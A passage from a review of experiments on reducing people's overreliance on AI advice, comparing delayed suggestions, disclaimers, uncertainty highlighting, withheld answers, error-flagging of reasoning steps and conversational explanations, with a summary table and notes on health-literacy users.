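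However, the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% of those made to think first and 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately. People also rated the system as more complex when they had to think first. Those who liked and trusted it most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so satisfaction ratings would mislead designers.

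Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites a more promising design, in which the AI phrased its assessment as a question. This improved people's judgement more than an explanation did.

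### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs for language models. They recruited 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers varied the advice in one of these ways:

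- A disclaimer at the end told people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words the model had been least sure of when it generated them.
- The advice led up to an answer without stating it. For the jars, people had to do the last calculation themselves.

All three designs reduced overreliance in at least some of the tests. But the researchers conclude that the designs generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, which they measured by dividing H by F. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04), but this was the only significant result out of twelve such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

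The ratio is also a questionable measure because cautious readers score higher even when they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones scores 2.2, while one who accepts 93% and 69% scores 1.3, although both have a d′ of about 1, which means they distinguish right from wrong answers about equally well. On the logic questions, d′ was 0.26 with the plain advice, 0.36 with highlighting, 0.53 with the withheld answer and 0.70 with the disclaimer. The designs may have helped people a little, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. F also includes some harmless mistakes here, since it counts people who switched from one wrong option to another.

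Withholding the answer worked badly in the jar task. People relied on good advice, meaning they moved more than halfway towards it, 80% of the time when they saw the number and 45% when they had to calculate it. Reliance on bad advice fell less, from 61% to 45%. Many people evidently decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort, which fits the cost-benefit account.

People rated the advice as less helpful with all three designs, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. When the answer was withheld, people took up to nearly twice as long as they had spent on the question alone, whereas the disclaimer added little time. Disclaimers may become less effective, however, as people get used to seeing the same sentence under every answer.

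An earlier classroom experiment also gives disclaimers some support. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment. The tutor handled the main question poorly. After consulting it, students lost a tenth of the available marks on average but grew more confident. A disclaimer may have made them less willing to follow the tutor's bad advice. But because the advice was mostly bad, the experiment couldn't show whether the disclaimer would also have discouraged them from following good advice.

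### Marking suspect steps

Software can point to the steps that look wrong instead of raising doubts about a whole answer. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built an error detector for long reasoning traces, which checks each claim in one of two ways. For factual claims, it searches the web and flags the claim if the sources refute it, if they conflict or if there are none. For logical steps, it translates the step and its premises into formulas and flags the step if the conclusion doesn't strictly follow.

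Most of the sentences the display flags are sound, partly because ordinary arguments leave many assumptions unstated. A correct answer about sertraline could easily come with several red marks, and a user who can't judge the flagged sentences might reject the answer.

Both traces that people examined with the tool contained errors, so the evaluation didn't test how they would treat a sound trace. Several participants complained that the tool "only marks it but does not resolve it". The interactive diagrams that Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested are more promising for finding errors, though the evidence comes only from school arithmetic.

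### Asking the AI to explain itself

A conversation might help people more than a fixed explanation because they can ask about whatever they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants made a decision, saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group saw only the prediction. Another could explore explanations on a dashboard, such as which features of the application most affected the prediction. The others got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot that followed a script, used the script to question people's own reasons, or ran on GPT-4.

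| Interface | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy | Time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 43% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 77% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that questioned people's reasons | 52% | 74% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 89% | 63% | 62 min |

The two middle columns cover only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. All four explanation interfaces greatly increased the share of wrong advice that people followed, and this share was significantly higher with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group matched the AI's accuracy of 70%.

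The percentages look unreliable. People who saw only the prediction switched to the AI's answer after 31% of all disagreements, which is lower than both figures in their row. This may be due to how the researchers averaged over people who never faced one kind of disagreement. Comparisons between groups should be less affected, because everyone made their first decision before seeing an explanation.

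Neither scripted chatbot differed significantly from the dashboard in how well people understood the AI or how much they trusted it, so the paper's tests don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface increased both. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse at naming the features that had influenced the AI's prediction. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding. The conversations in this experiment were about another system's prediction, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that answers questions about its own advice.

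### The designs side by side

The k column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one for the design to do more good than harm, assuming the AI is right 95% of the time. "Any" means the design lowered F without lowering H.

| What was shown, and the comparison | Who took part | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | k | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
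| First-person hedge, or no hedge | 92 adults, medical questions | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 7 | Less desire to use the AI |
| Impersonal hedge, or no hedge | 94 adults, medical questions | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 15 | 0.4 minutes more per question |
| Arguments for both sides, or one | 32 crowdworkers, fact-checking | 87% → 73% | 65% → 44% | 13 | A second argument to read |
| Delayed suggestion, or immediate | 199 crowdworkers, meals | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 6 | Seems more complex |
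| Disclaimer, or plain advice | 199 crowdworkers, logic | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | Any | Seems less helpful |
| Disclaimer, or plain advice | The same people, jars | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 14 | Seems less helpful |
| Highlighted words, or plain advice | 197 crowdworkers, logic | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 15 | Slower, lower ratings |
| Highlighted words, or plain advice | The same people, jars | 80% → 80% | 61% → 58% | Any | Slower, lower ratings |
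| Withheld answer, or plain advice | 199 crowdworkers, logic | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 8 | Slower, seems less helpful |
| Withheld answer, or plain advice | The same people, jars | 80% → 45% | 61% → 45% | 42 | Nearly twice the time |
| GPT-4 chatbot, or dashboard | 122 people, loans | 50% → 48% | 71% → 89% | None | 28 minutes more |
| Marked reasoning steps, no comparison | 16 people, flawed traces | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Many false alarms |

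Most of the designs reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than they reduce acceptance of right ones, except for the withheld answer in the jar task and the GPT-4 chatbot. But many of the individual changes could be due to chance, so small differences in k don't mean much. k is probably also somewhat too high for the logic, jar and loan tasks, because their percentages cover only cases where people disagreed with the AI, and an AI is right less often in those cases.

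A k of 7 or even 15 is plausible for a chatbot that tells someone two medicines are safe to take together, but not for one that tells them to see a doctor about a headache. So it could make sense for a chatbot to hedge reassurance more readily than warnings. None of these experiments tested a design that treats the two differently.

### Health questions and low health literacy

Only two of the designs in the table have been tested on health-related tasks. Hedges were tested on factual medical questions and delayed suggestions on food choices, and neither test put the participants' own health at stake. None of the experiments in the table reports results by participants' health literacy.

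The designs differ in how much they require of readers. Arguments for both sides require people to compare two pieces of technical text, which would be hard for someone who struggles with one. Thinking first helps only if people know enough to form their own sensible view. Hedges and disclaimers take a second to read, but neither helps much unless people have a better source to turn to. Participants in the medical experiment had the web. Nearly all of those without AI searched it, and that group answered 74% of the questions correctly. Someone who can't find or follow a good health page may respond to "I'm not sure" by guessing or by rejecting correct advice. A hedge that also refers them to a pharmacist or a nurse helpline might suit them better.
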